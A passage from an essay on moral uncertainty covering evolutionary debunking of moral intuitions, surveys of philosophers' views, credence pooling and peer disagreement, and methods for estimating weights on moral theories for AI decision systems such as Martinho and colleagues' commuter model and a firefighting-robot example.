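Kahane thinks that if evolution has influenced some of our moral beliefs more than others, and we can roughly tell how much, we should lower our confidence in each accordingly. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 50% chance that her recoil comes entirely from an evolved aversion that doesn't track the truth, and that her original figures hold if it doesn't. The probability that her reaction depends on whether pushing is wrong then falls from 0.3 to 0.15, the likelihood ratio falls from 1.5 to about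 1.21, and her credence in D is about 55%.

As with framing, she should check that her figures don't already include this correction. An evolutionary explanation gives her a reason to lower the 0.3 only if it is more damaging than the explanations she had already considered.

A debunking argument affects only the intuitions it explains. Ten independent reactions as strong as her recoil would have given her 98% credence in D. If six of them are about bodily force and she discounts those six completely, the other four still support a credence of about 84%. An aversion to pushing people doesn't explain why deontologists also object to lying, coercion and broken promises.

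Debunkers can offer other explanations for those intuitions. Singer traces ideas of fairness to the exchange of favours among social animals. A monkey that picks parasites off another expects the same in return, and one that fails to reciprocate may be attacked or shunned. He explains special duties to relatives by the genes that relatives share.

Kahane points out that such evolutionary explanations still lack most of the necessary evidence, but that a debunker doesn't need to know exactly how a moral disposition evolved. If it spread by genetic chance instead of natural selection, it would be even less likely to track the truth.

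### Unfamiliar problems

In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, Greene (2014) also gives an argument that doesn't depend on which features of a case are morally relevant. He compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. People's automatic reactions come from their genes, their culture and their own experience, so it would be a "cognitive miracle" if they worked well on problems that none of these had prepared people for. For unfamiliar problems, Greene recommends the manual mode of conscious reasoning, which he thinks favours certain forms of consequentialism.

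It is hard to say which problems are unfamiliar. On Singer's account, pushing is an ancient way to kill someone and pulling a lever is a new one, so people's reaction to the push might be more trustworthy. Greene could say that the unfamiliar part is killing one person to save five. But to show that experience has prepared people badly for such a case, he would have to show that their aversion to the killing is mistaken, which is the question at issue.

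He does suggest a sign of error that we can recognize without knowing the right answer. If two people agree about the facts but have conflicting intuitions about what to do, at least one of their automatic reactions is mistaken. If neither knows which, both should trust their reactions less. This is a reason to move the likelihood ratios on both sides closer to 1, but it doesn't favor U. Conscious reasoning also needs premises, and a Kantian can reason as carefully as a utilitarian.

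### Whether impartiality escapes

Singer thinks that some utilitarian intuitions survive the debunking. Evolution favours caring about relatives and people who reciprocate, but caring about strangers merely because they are human brings little advantage. He infers that the judgment that five deaths are worse than one isn't a product of our evolutionary past and may be what he calls a rational intuition. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer developed this argument in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012), claiming that evolution easily explains why people think they have special reason to look after themselves, but not why anyone would think that a stranger's good matters just as much.

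Kahane had already answered Singer's version. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his garden. Someone tells him that his garden isn't special, so if he counts any grass he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting the grass in one garden is pointless, so is counting it everywhere. Similarly, if evolution has discredited our concern for our relatives, we can't rescue that concern by extending it to everyone.

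Utilitarians also need an account of well-being, and the belief that pain is bad is about as easy to explain by evolution as any moral belief, because animals that avoid injury leave more offspring. A utilitarian might reply that people learn that pain is bad from feeling it, whatever evolution has led them to believe. That may justify the belief that pain is bad, but it doesn't show that a stranger's pain counts as much as one's own. Kahane doubts that anything like utilitarianism would survive if we discarded every belief that evolution had distorted, and he suspects that the result would be closer to Nietzsche's views than to Singer's.

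### Street's dilemma

If evolution can discredit both partial and impartial concern, the argument may extend to every judgment about value. Sharon Street argued in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Creatures that judge life to be worth living tend to leave more descendants than those that cherish death. Darwin thought that if humans had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

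Street argues against objectivism, the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks about them. Objectivists could say that natural selection led people towards the objective truths about value, but this is biologically implausible. If they instead say that selection had nothing to do with those truths, then most of our judgments about value are probably wrong, since so many of them come from selection.

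Street concludes that objectivism is false. Richard Joyce gives a similar argument about morality but concludes that people's moral beliefs are unjustified. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova describes objectivism, which she calls evaluative realism, as the usual target of such arguments.

The two conclusions affect the woman's credences differently. If Joyce is right, all her moral intuitions have a likelihood ratio of 1, so she is left with her prior. If she based that prior partly on the intuition that everyone's well-being matters, she may lose her reasons for it too.

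If Street is right, the argument against trusting our recoil from the push fails. That argument depends on the assumption that moral truths are independent of what people value, and that evolution gave us no way of tracking them. If moral truth instead depends on what a person would value after careful reflection, the recoil may be quite good evidence that pushing is wrong. Kahane notes an odd consequence, which is that someone could have reason to change her mind about utilitarianism simply because she had changed her mind about objectivism.

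Someone unsure about objectivism can average the two cases. Suppose the woman's credence in objectivism is 50%, whichever of her two theories is true. She thinks evolution fully debunks her recoil if objectivism is true, and she keeps the original ratio of 1.5 if it is false. Her credence in D is then about 55%, the same as when she had doubts about the evolutionary explanation.

An evolutionary argument against deontology alone works only if evolution undermines some of our beliefs about value but not all of them. Kahane thinks it would then undermine a great many, including beliefs that utilitarians need.

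### Debunking both sides

Greene finds it uncomfortable to say that people may ignore distant children in need if those children fail to move them only because of an accident of evolution. Kahane replies that an egoist can use the same argument and say it is uncomfortable to make sacrifices for other people if she cares about them only because of an accident of evolution. Both arguments count against treating near and distant people differently, but the first supports caring about everyone and the second supports caring only about oneself. Evolution gives no reason to prefer either, so someone who accepts only the first is relying on the moral view she was trying to support.

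The woman's two intuitions show how much this matters. Her intuition that a stranger's well-being matters as much as anyone else's exactly offset her recoil from the push. Starting from even odds, her credences now depend on which of the two she discounts completely:

| Intuition discounted | Credence in D | Credence in U |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% |
| Recoil from the push | 40% | 60% |
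| Impartiality | 60% | 40% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

If she examines only the origins of her recoil, she will end up favouring U, even if all her conclusions about it are correct. She needs to ask the same questions about her intuition of impartiality and answer them without relying on either theory. If she discounts both intuitions by half, they still cancel out.

Origins other than evolution are also worth checking. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people a lifetime of pleasant experiences, and most philosophers think this example refutes hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. In a passage Kahane cites, Tim Mulgan points out that many undergraduates don't find it convincing. Few of those students go on to graduate school in philosophy, and fewer still become professional philosophers. So the consensus may partly reflect who stays in philosophy rather than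 how good the example is.

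## Using the opinions of professional philosophers

Someone who distrusts her own intuitions might ask what professional philosophers believe, since they have spent years on the arguments. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked them in the PhilPapers Surveys of 2009 and 2020. PhilPapers calls the project "an exercise in the sociology of philosophy". No family of moral theories had majority support in either year.

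### What the surveys found

In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed philosophers, mainly faculty at 99 departments selected largely by ranking. PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results* gives the answers of 931 of these faculty members. About 68% would turn the trolley in Switch and 8% would not. The survey had no question about Footbridge.

According to PhilPapers' *Target Population*, the 2020 survey covered a wider group of 7,685 philosophers, made up of regular faculty in six English-speaking countries and philosophers elsewhere who had published in English. About 23% (1,785) replied, and they could now endorse several answers to the same question. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* therefore gives two shares for each theory. One counts everyone who accepted or leaned towards the theory, and the other, which is smaller, leaves out people who also endorsed another.

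| Group | Deontology | Consequentialism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, leading departments | 26% | 24% | 18% |
| 2020, all, counting multiple answers | 32% | 31% | 37% |
| 2020, all, single answers only | 20% | 21% | 25% |
| 2020, leading departments, single answers only | 23% | 22% | 19% |
| 2020, normative ethicists at leading departments, single answers only | 27% | 20% | 17% |

In 2020, deontology was slightly more popular than consequentialism if we count multiple answers, and slightly less popular if we don't. About a third of respondents in each year gave some other answer, which in 2020 included endorsing a combination.

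Support for each theory hardly changed between 2009 and 2020 on the comparison PhilPapers recommends, which uses only single answers and a set of 100 departments similar to those of 2009. Even this comparison is rough, because the 2020 figures in the table leave out people who skipped the question. Comparing the table's first two rows instead would misleadingly suggest that support for virtue ethics had doubled. Among specialists in normative ethics, the field that studies moral theories, virtue ethics gained some support and deontology lost some, though deontology remained the most popular.

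In Footbridge, 56% of all respondents in 2020 said that one ought not to push the man and 22% said that one ought to. In Switch, 63% would turn the trolley and 13% would not. At the leading departments, 70% of normative ethicists opposed pushing the man, compared with 58% of all faculty.

In *Bioethicists Today*, Pierson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 824 bioethicists in the United States, about 48% of those they contacted, and found that deontology was the least accepted major approach. Reis-Dennis (2024) discusses this result in *Disrespect for Deontology*. A person who wants to follow the experts therefore has to choose which experts to follow, because normative ethicists lean towards deontology, philosophers as a whole lean towards virtue ethics, and bioethicists lean away from deontology.

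Philosophers agree much more about practical questions than about theories. Of the bioethicists, 87% thought abortion permissible and only 15% thought it permissible to offer payment for organs. In another recent survey, of 364 philosophers, mostly ethicists, support was split almost evenly among the main theories, but 91% of those who took a side thought abortion should be legal in the first trimester. This agreement gives little reason to favor one theory over another, since supporters of all three families evidently reach the same verdict.

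### Why a share is not a credence

Suppose that 100 philosophers each have a credence of 0.4 in deontology and 0.3 in each of its two rivals. If a survey asks which theory they lean towards, they may all answer "deontology", which gives it a 100% share even though each of them thinks it is probably false.

The PhilPapers Surveys let people choose between "accept" and "lean towards", but the published totals usually combine the two. Econlib (2009) gives the separate counts for all 3,226 people who took the first survey, including students. Of these, 28% accepted moral realism, roughly the view that there are objective moral facts, and 24% leaned towards it, so nearly half of its supporters chose the weaker answer.

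For comparisons over time, PhilPapers also converts each answer into a score. Accepting a view counts as 100, leaning towards it as 75, a neutral answer as 50, leaning towards a rival as 25, and rejecting it as 0. These scores can't be read as credences, because one person's scores for rival theories can add up to more than 100. For example, someone who leans towards deontology scores 75 for deontology and 25 each for consequentialism and virtue ethics, a total of 125.

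The options are also families of theories, so a total utilitarian and a consequentialist who would never push the man give the same answer. They are neither exclusive nor exhaustive, and Bourget and Chalmers accept in *Editors' thoughts* that this was often true of their options. Thirty normative ethicists wrote in "pluralism" or "pluralist". On a separate question, 34% of respondents favoured particularism, which was not an option in the question about theories.

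A philosopher who endorses both consequentialism and virtue ethics presumably doesn't believe that two conflicting theories are both completely true. She may think that each is right about part of morality, or she may be undecided between them. Dividing her credence between the two would make sense only if she is undecided, and we can't tell from the totals which she meant.

More philosophers favoured consequentialism (31%) than favoured pushing the man (22%), although classical utilitarianism requires the push. Philosophers who combined consequentialism with another theory could account for the whole gap, since only 21% endorsed consequentialism alone. But the totals don't show whether the people who would push are the same people who endorse consequentialism.

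### Averaging credences

Linear pooling is the simplest way to combine the credences of several people. If person *i* has credence Pᵢ(T) in a theory T and receives a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the pooled credence is

P(T) = w₁P₁(T) + w₂P₂(T) + … + wₙPₙ(T)

With equal weights, this is the ordinary average. If everyone's credences obey the rules of probability, so do the pooled ones.

To apply linear pooling to the PhilPapers Surveys, we have to treat respondents as if they were certain of the theory they chose. If we take the single answers from 2020 and scale them to total 100%, deontology gets 30%, consequentialism 32% and virtue ethics 38%. The same calculation for the normative ethicists gives 42%, 31% and 27%. In both cases, we also have to assume that the people who gave other answers would have divided in the same proportions.

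Pooling would have problems even if the surveys had asked for credences. Two philosophers might begin at even odds between deontology (D) and utilitarianism (U), consider independent evidence, and each become 80% sure of D. Their average credence in D is 80%, and an average can never exceed the highest credence in the group. But each philosopher's evidence favoured D by 4:1, so someone who had both pieces of evidence would reach odds of 16:1, or about 94%.

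The result can also depend on when we take the average. Suppose that one philosopher has a credence of 0.9 in D and another has 0.1, so their average is 0.5. If an argument then favours D by 4 : 1, the average rises to 0.8. But if both philosophers update on the argument first, they reach about 0.97 and 0.31, and the average is only 0.64. Averaging the logarithms of their odds gives 0.8 in either order. With that method, however, one person with a credence of 1 overrides everyone who is less than certain, so we cannot use it for survey answers that we treat as certainties.

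### Treating opinions as evidence

The alternative is to treat each philosopher as a witness. The weight of her opinion then depends on how reliable she is and whether she reached it independently of the others.

In an invented example, a question has two possible answers, A and B, and each judge has a 51% chance of choosing the right one. If the judges are independent, each vote for A multiplies the odds of A by 0.51/0.49, and each vote for B divides them by the same number. Only the size of the lead matters. If 100 judges split 55 to 45 in favour of A, the likelihood ratio is

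(0.51/0.49)¹⁰ ≈ 1.5

and if 1,000 judges split in the same proportion, the lead is 100 and the ratio is

(0.51/0.49)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55

If we start from even odds, the smaller group's votes raise our confidence in A to 60%, and the larger group's raise it to 98%. The Marquis de Condorcet used this kind of reasoning in 1785 to argue that a large majority is very likely to be right if each voter does slightly better than chance. Linear pooling gives 55% for both groups if every judge is certain of her vote.

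This result depends on the judges being slightly better than chance. If each were right only 49% of the time, the same 1,000 votes would favour B by 55 to 1. Someone who thinks 51% and 49% equally likely should learn nothing from the vote. If she is 75% sure that the figure is 51% and otherwise thinks it is 49%, the votes favour A by about 2.9 to 1. Adding more judges could never raise that ratio above 3 to 1, because her confidence in the group's answer is limited by her confidence that its members are better than chance.

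Independence is even harder to justify. In the 2020 survey, roughly 975 philosophers opposed pushing the man and 382 favoured it. If each had a 51% chance of being right, independently of the others, the odds that one ought not to push would be about 20 billion to 1. No one should be that confident, because philosophers read the same articles, discuss the same cases and learn from one another.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the correlation between any two judges is ρ, then *n* judges are worth about

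n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of only 0.01 reduces 1,000 judges to about 91, and a 55 to 45 split among them then gives a ratio of about 1.4 instead of 55. With a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 are worth only about 10.

The woman in the two-theory example has already updated on her own recoil from the push. If philosophers oppose pushing because they recoil too, she mainly learns from their answers that her reaction is common, which she could have guessed. She should count their answers as evidence only to the extent that, given her own recoil, one theory makes those answers more likely than the other does.

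For the question about moral theories, she would also need other estimates, such as how often philosophers would choose virtue ethics if deontology were true, which no survey measures.

### Whether philosophers are experts

Nobody can test philosophers' moral expertise directly, because there is no list of correct moral answers. Horvath and Wiegmann explain that defenders of this expertise compare philosophers to experts in fields such as law or mathematics. The comparison with mathematics is strained, because mathematicians mostly agree on which proofs work.

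Philosophers' training should help, because they practise finding ambiguities and invalid steps, and they know objections that a beginner would miss. But in the experiments on order and wording, their reactions to cases were no steadier than those of other academics. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, defends the usual methods of normative ethics against sceptics who rely on such findings. Even if philosophers' first reactions to a trolley case are no better than anyone else's, philosophers may be better at working out what follows from those reactions. In that case, studying their arguments would be more useful than counting how many of them accept each theory.

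Selection can also produce agreement without expertise, since those who stay in the field often learn from teachers who were selected in the same way. This may help explain why 77% of philosophers in 2020 said they wouldn't enter Nozick's experience machine.

Bioethics shows clearer signs of selection. In the survey by Pierson and colleagues, 87% of bioethicists were liberal, compared with 25% of Americans. In *At the Table or On the Menu*, Cranston (2024), who writes for a Christian medical organisation, takes this as evidence of bias in the field. Careful study might lead people to liberal conclusions, so the imbalance doesn't show that bioethicists are wrong. But if most of them were liberals before they entered the field, their agreement isn't a product of their expertise. Pierson and colleagues warn that a consensus isn't necessarily correct.

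Surveys add a further selection effect. Bourget and Chalmers report that philosophers outside the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking departments, often felt alienated by the questions in their 2020 survey. Those philosophers may have been less willing to respond, and more than three-quarters of the target population did not take part. *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference* warns that automatic deference to a narrow group of supposed experts can entrench their prejudices.

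One possible test of ethicists is how they live. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, eating meat and keeping in touch with one's mother. They checked some of the answers against direct evidence of behaviour. The ethicists held somewhat stricter views on several issues, such as charity and vegetarianism, but they did not behave significantly better than both other groups on any issue. A later survey of professors in German-speaking countries found much the same, except that the ethicists there reported eating less meat.

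This is disappointing, but it is little evidence of whether ethicists know more about morality. Schwitzgebel and Rust describe several ways moral reflection might work. It might uncover moral truths without motivating people to act on them, in which case ethicists would know more than their colleagues. It might have no effect. Or it might help people excuse what they already do, which could leave ethicists further from the truth. Any of these could explain why ethicists behave no better. Their stricter views on meat and charity are some evidence against the idea that they are making excuses, because people looking for excuses would be more likely to relax their standards.

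The test also relies on moral assumptions. To conclude that a vegetarian behaves better than her colleagues, we first have to decide that eating meat is wrong. And even if ethicists were much better people than other professors, this wouldn't help us choose between deontology and utilitarianism, both of which recommend honesty and generosity.

### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally well informed about a question and equally good at thinking about it. According to conciliationism, someone who finds that a peer disagrees with her should move towards the peer's view. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) defends the equal weight view, on which she should give the peer's judgment as much weight as her own. In the simplest version, if she has a credence of 0.6 in D and her peer has 0.2, both should move to 0.4.

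The idea works well for arithmetic. If two equally careful friends divide a restaurant bill and get different answers, neither has reason to assume the other made the mistake. Sidgwick thought the same applied to ethics, so he required general agreement before accepting a principle as self-evident.

Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores the original evidence. Suppose the arguments support a credence of 0.8 in D. One philosopher weighs them correctly and arrives at 0.8, while her peer misjudges them and arrives at 0.2. If both move to 0.5, the philosopher who reasoned well gives up a justified credence because her peer reasoned badly. A conciliationist can reply that she can't tell from her own perspective that she is the one who reasoned well. This seems right as advice, but Kelly can still insist that a person who has responded correctly to her evidence has better grounds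 than one who hasn't.

Elga himself doubted that the equal weight view requires much compromise in ethics. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too. Each thinks the other is wrong about many of these questions, and so doesn't regard her as a peer. A utilitarian could refuse to regard a deontologist as a peer for the same reason, if they disagree about promises, charity and punishment.

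A utilitarian who uses utilitarianism to decide whose opinion on utilitarianism counts can dismiss her opponents too easily. David Christensen holds that a person should assess her opponent's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute. But if the two sides dispute nearly every moral question that separates their theories, they may have little left by which to judge anyone's moral reliability. They can still compare intelligence, knowledge and care, but supporters of all the main theories seem evenly matched on these.

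Another problem for conciliationism is that capable philosophers reject it, so a conciliationist who treats them as peers has to become less confident in it. In the 2020 survey, 70% of those who answered the question thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. If they are right, a peer's disagreement doesn't prove that either person has been irrational. The disagreement can still be a reason for doubt, since at least one of two conflicting theories is false even if both supporters are reasonable.

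The number of peers on each side matters too. Someone who is 95% sure of utilitarianism should be troubled that most philosophers don't favour consequentialism of any kind, unless she can explain their error without assuming that she is right. Someone who divides her credence fairly evenly between the three families has much less reason to change it. The survey gives more reason to revise credences about particular cases. About 72% of the philosophers who took a side on Footbridge opposed the push. Utilitarianism implies that pushing isn't wrong, so anyone who adopted 72% as her credence that it is wrong could give utilitarianism at most 28%.

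## Estimating weights from data on people's moral judgments

The woman in the two-theory example could leave her credence in deontology somewhere between 51% and 73%, but a program that weighs several moral theories by multiplying credences by values needs a single number for each credence.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained simulated agents to act on several moral theories at once. The agents learned by trial and error in small grid worlds modelled on trolley problems, and their actions were scored separately under each theory. Ecoffet and Lehman assumed fixed credences in the theories, and suggested that these could come from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of people with a stake in the system. They left the question of how an agent might revise its credences from experience to future research.

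### Three kinds of commuter

In *Computer Says I Don't Know*, Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) showed how to estimate weights for moral theories from data. They used a 2017 experiment in which 99 Dutch people who regularly drove to work judged proposed transport schemes. Each scheme would either raise or lower car tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes per working day, serious injuries by 100 a year and road deaths by five a year. Every participant supported or opposed each of the 16 possible combinations, which produced 1,584 choices.

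Martinho and colleagues inferred people's values from these choices with a method from economics called discrete choice analysis. It assumes that a person's choice depends on the value V that she gives each option, plus a random error. On the usual assumption about the error, the probability that she supports a scheme is

P(support) = exp(V(scheme)) / [exp(V(scheme)) + exp(V(status quo))]

Here V(scheme) is the sum of the four changes, each multiplied by a weight. A latent class model adds the assumption that the population contains several groups, or classes, each with its own weights. They are "latent" because nobody knows beforehand who belongs to which class or what its members care about. With three classes, the probability that a randomly chosen person supports scheme *a* is

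P(a) = P(1) × P₁(a) + P(2) × P₂(a) + P(3) × P₃(a)

where P(1) is the first class's share of the population and P₁(a) is the probability that one of its members supports the scheme. A computer searches for the shares and weights that make the observed choices most probable.

The table gives the value that each class puts on each improvement. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding, and the last row follows from the values that Martinho and colleagues report for whole schemes.)

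| Class | Share | €300 less tax | 20 minutes less travel | 100 fewer serious injuries | 5 fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially driven | 14% | 2.56 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Want-it-alls | 65% | 0.97 | 0.33 | 1.92 | 1.41 |
| Efficient | 22% | 1.02 | 1.72 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Average, weighted by share | | 1.20 | 0.60 | 1.43 | 1.07 |
| Model with only one class | 100% | 0.98 | 0.52 | 1.11 | 0.79 |

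The want-it-alls cared most about safety and were reluctant to support any scheme without a substantial improvement. The efficient class cared most about time. In the financially driven class, only the weight on tax was clearly different from zero.

One scheme would have cut tax and travel time but caused 100 more serious injuries and five more deaths a year. According to the model, a financially driven person would support it with a probability of about 0.92, an efficient person with 0.60 and a want-it-all with 0.03. Weighting these probabilities by each group's share gives about 27% support overall.

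To turn these results into a decision rule for an AI system, Martinho and colleagues started from MacAskill's formula for expected moral value and replaced the credence in each theory with the share of the population in each class:

V(a) = P(1) × V₁(a) + P(2) × V₂(a) + P(3) × V₃(a)

They call a system that uses this formula morally uncertain, and one that uses the one-class model morally certain.

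### An average with no uncertainty left in it

The two systems ranked the 16 original schemes in the same order. Martinho and colleagues then generated 5,000 random pairs of schemes, and the systems chose differently in 85 of them, or 1.7%. The researchers take these cases as a sign that it matters whether a system allows for moral uncertainty.

The arithmetic suggests a different explanation. Because a scheme's value is a weighted sum of its consequences, averaging the three classes' values for a scheme gives the same result as averaging their weights first. Preventing five deaths is worth 0.56, 1.41 and 0.36 to the three classes, or 1.07 on average. A system completely certain of the fourth row of the table would make the same choices as the "uncertain" system.

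The 85 disagreements therefore come from the small differences between the last two rows. Preventing five deaths counts about 1.8 times as much as saving every commuter 20 minutes a day on the averaged weights, and about 1.5 times as much on the one-class weights. This difference can change a close decision, but so could any small change to the weights of a system based on only one moral view.

Allowing for several moral views could make a larger difference if some of them weren't linear. Suppose that one class refused any scheme that cost a life. A fixed weight on deaths can't represent this refusal, because large enough tax cuts would outweigh it. Martinho and colleagues suggest trying models with such "taboo" trade-offs in future. Even with such models, the survey couldn't detect a ban on using people as means, because it recorded how many people would die but not how they would die.

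### Choices that fix the shares

The shares of 14%, 65% and 22% also depend on the decision to have three classes. To compare models, Martinho and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion, a relative of Akaike's score with a heavier penalty for adjustable parts:

k ln(N) − 2 ln(L)

N is the number of choices, and k and L have the same meanings as before. Lower scores are better. The models with one, two, three and four classes scored about 1,479, 1,400, 1,370 and 1,361. The four-class model, the largest they tried, therefore scored best, and a model with more classes might have scored better still. They kept three classes because they thought four or more would be too many to interpret, and because the fourth class improved ln(L) by less than 4% of its value in the one-class model.

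This is a sensible way to write a readable paper, but a fourth class would have drawn members from the other three and changed their shares. It also fits poorly with the paper's advice that designers should use criteria of this kind to decide how much moral diversity to build into a system.

Sampling error matters too. With 99 respondents, 14% is about 14 people, and chance alone could easily move that share by seven percentage points in either direction.

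The formula also assumes that random error is equally large for everyone. We can infer from people's choices only how large their values are relative to their errors. If two classes had the same priorities but one chose more consistently, that class would get larger weights. Its members would count for more than their share in the average, even if they cared no more about the outcome than anyone else.

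Finally, Martinho and colleagues treat each class's weights as its morality because the choices affected human well-being. But the survey told respondents that the changes in tax and travel time would apply to them personally. A driver who looked mainly at the tax may have been thinking about his own bank balance, without believing that five deaths a year were morally unimportant. The system gives his preference a weight of 14% whether it reflects his moral views or his self-interest.

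Martinho and colleagues decline to match the classes to moral theories such as deontology or consequentialism. They are right to be cautious, but this means their results don't give a designer a credence in utilitarianism.

### Classes built from arguments

A model can also give each person her own weights instead of sorting people into classes. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), by Richard Kim and colleagues, does this with answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare. Its hierarchical Bayesian model assumes that each person's weights vary around the average of her group. If she has answered only a few questions, her estimated weights stay close to that average, and her own answers have more influence as she gives more of them. This helps predict what a particular person would choose, but it doesn't produce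 a list of theories with a share for each.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) came closer to such a list in *Norm conflicts and morality*. They asked people in four English-speaking countries to judge dilemmas in which one person's death would prevent a larger or smaller harm to others. The death was the means of preventing the harm in some versions and a side effect in others. Participants then read two fictitious people's opposing answers and each one's criticism of the other. They said which criticisms they found compelling and which person's work should be approved. Approval determines who gets paid on that website.

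From these judgments of other people's arguments, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer sorted 787 participants into four classes:

- The largest class (54.1%) sided with the deontologist whether the death was a means or a side effect.
- A class of 21.7% sided with the utilitarian in both cases.
- A class of 10.4% rejected killing as a means but accepted it as a side effect, in line with the doctrine of double effect.
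- The remaining 13.7% leaned strongly towards neither side, but thought people were obliged to make sacrifices for distant strangers.

Four classes again fitted best, and four was again the largest number that the researchers tried.

The classes don't match the moral theories their labels suggest very well. Members of the "utilitarian" class generally thought it permissible, not obligatory, to give up luxuries to save strangers' lives, although utilitarianism would usually require it. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer conclude that these participants had a real moral concern to reduce harm, but only in this kind of dilemma. The 21.7% is therefore a poor measure even of how many people accept utilitarianism. The last class doesn't represent a rival theory either, since one can consistently believe both that people must help strangers and that they may not use anyone as a means.

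Participants' own verdicts on the dilemmas also differed from the positions they endorsed. Only about a tenth consistently defended the distinction between means and side effects when judging other people's arguments, but it influenced verdicts in all four classes. A designer who estimated the classes from these verdicts might therefore get different shares, and would need a reason to prefer one set of data to the other.

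### People who are torn

The commuters' model assumes that everyone belongs to exactly one class and treats any wavering as random error, so it cannot represent someone who is undecided between two moral views.

In an experiment with 605 people, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer let some participants skip a dilemma when they couldn't decide and required the others to give a verdict. Those who could skip did so more often when saving more lives meant breaking a moral rule than when the rule and the number of lives saved supported the same answer. They also felt more confident in the verdicts they gave. When people have to answer, some verdicts seem to come from people who haven't made up their minds.

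Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, describe someone who wants an automated system to save as many people as possible and also to protect her family. If she has to choose between her mother and 1,000 strangers, she may have no answer she would stand by. Forcing her to choose at best hides the conflict, and at worst makes her answer arbitrarily, so that the designer draws the wrong conclusion about her priorities. The paper's simulations suggest that letting people report indecision can also reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

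The model that Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer fitted to their data does have a place for inner conflict. In it, C is the probability that the consequences activate a response and N is the corresponding probability for moral rules. If someone notices a conflict between them and resolves it, she follows the consequences with probability

C / (C + N)

With invented values of 0.3 for C and 0.6 for N, she would side with utilitarianism a third of the time. This frequency is not the same as a credence of one third in utilitarianism. She might side with it because she thinks it could be true, or because some dilemmas make the extra deaths easier to imagine.

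### A share in place of a credence

The central step in Martinho and colleagues' method is to redefine a credence in a theory as the share of people who hold it. They point out that shares, like credences, lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. But a theory's share can differ from people's credences in it, as it does in surveys of philosophers. If half of a population is certain of deontology and the other half is certain of utilitarianism, each theory has a share of 0.5, although no one is uncertain which theory is true.

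The best defence of the step appeals to fairness. A designer who used her own credences would impose her moral views on people who never agreed to them, and she might be overconfident. Using shares gives everyone an equal say. Researchers who want AI systems to respect the range of values in a society call this pluralistic or democratic value alignment. The idea is attractive for a publicly funded road scheme, where it seems right to take account of what the public cares about even if the public is partly mistaken.

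However, this reason for giving people a say doesn't show that their views are probably true. In a society where 90% of people approved of slavery, a designer who used shares as weights would give 0.9 to the view that slavery was permissible. Shares can also change for reasons unrelated to ethics. If the efficient commuters all switched to the train, the designer would give less weight to travel time after a new survey of drivers, even though nobody had found an argument against saving time. Conversely, a decisive new argument wouldn't affect the shares until it changed people's minds.

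A designer could still treat people's opinions as evidence about which theory is true, as she might treat the opinions of professional philosophers. But she would need to estimate how reliable and independent those opinions are, and the resulting credences could be very different from the shares of people who favor each theory.

The choice of interpretation also affects how a system should combine the weights. With stakes of 20 to 1, Harry sensibly orders the vegetarian dish if he has 10% credence that eating meat is gravely wrong. Suppose instead that 10% of citizens are certain it is gravely wrong and the other 90% are certain it is harmless. With the same stakes, the same formula would make a public canteen vegetarian. It is prudent to be cautious because of one's own doubts, but it is much harder to justify letting a tenth of the citizens decide what everyone eats because they think more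 is at stake.

Ecoffet and Lehman propose a principle that avoids this result. They suggest treating a theory's credence as the fraction of an imagined electorate that favours it. Each theory gets the same budget of votes to use over a series of decisions, and the system multiplies those votes by the theory's credence. A theory can use more votes on the decisions that matter most by its own standards, but it can't gain influence by assigning huge values to everything. They propose this mainly because there may be no common scale on which to compare the theories' values. The principle also suits shares better than a weighted sum does, because limiting a minority's influence makes more sense when the weights represent people than when they represent one person's doubts.

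### Adjusting the weights to the situation

Szabo and Modgil's *Accounting for Context* (2025) also starts from the proportion of people who support each theory, but adjusts it for each act. In its example, FROBO, a small firefighting robot, can save the contents of only one room in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. One room holds scarce insulin that many patients may need, and the other holds an unconscious patient.

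In the example, utilitarianism (U) starts with a weight of 0.6 and a deontological rule to rescue anyone in immediate danger (D) with 0.4. Whether the insulin would save lives depends on how long the blockade lasts, which a small robot has no time to work out. Szabo and Modgil therefore give utilitarianism a reliability score of 0.1 for the left room and 1 for the right. The deontological rule needs no forecast and scores 1 for both. On one of their two methods, FROBO multiplies each weight by its score and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the left room, this gives

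U : D = 0.6 × 0.1 : 0.4 × 1 = 0.06 : 0.4, or about 0.13 : 0.87

For the right room, the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The second method takes the smaller of the weight and the score instead of multiplying them, which gives weights of 0.2 and 0.8 for the left room.

Szabo and Modgil suppose that utilitarianism values saving the left room at 1 and the right at 0, while the deontological rule values them at 0 and 3. With the second method, the left room gets 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the right room gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so FROBO saves the patient. But without any adjustment, the totals would be 0.6 and 1.2, and FROBO would still save the patient.

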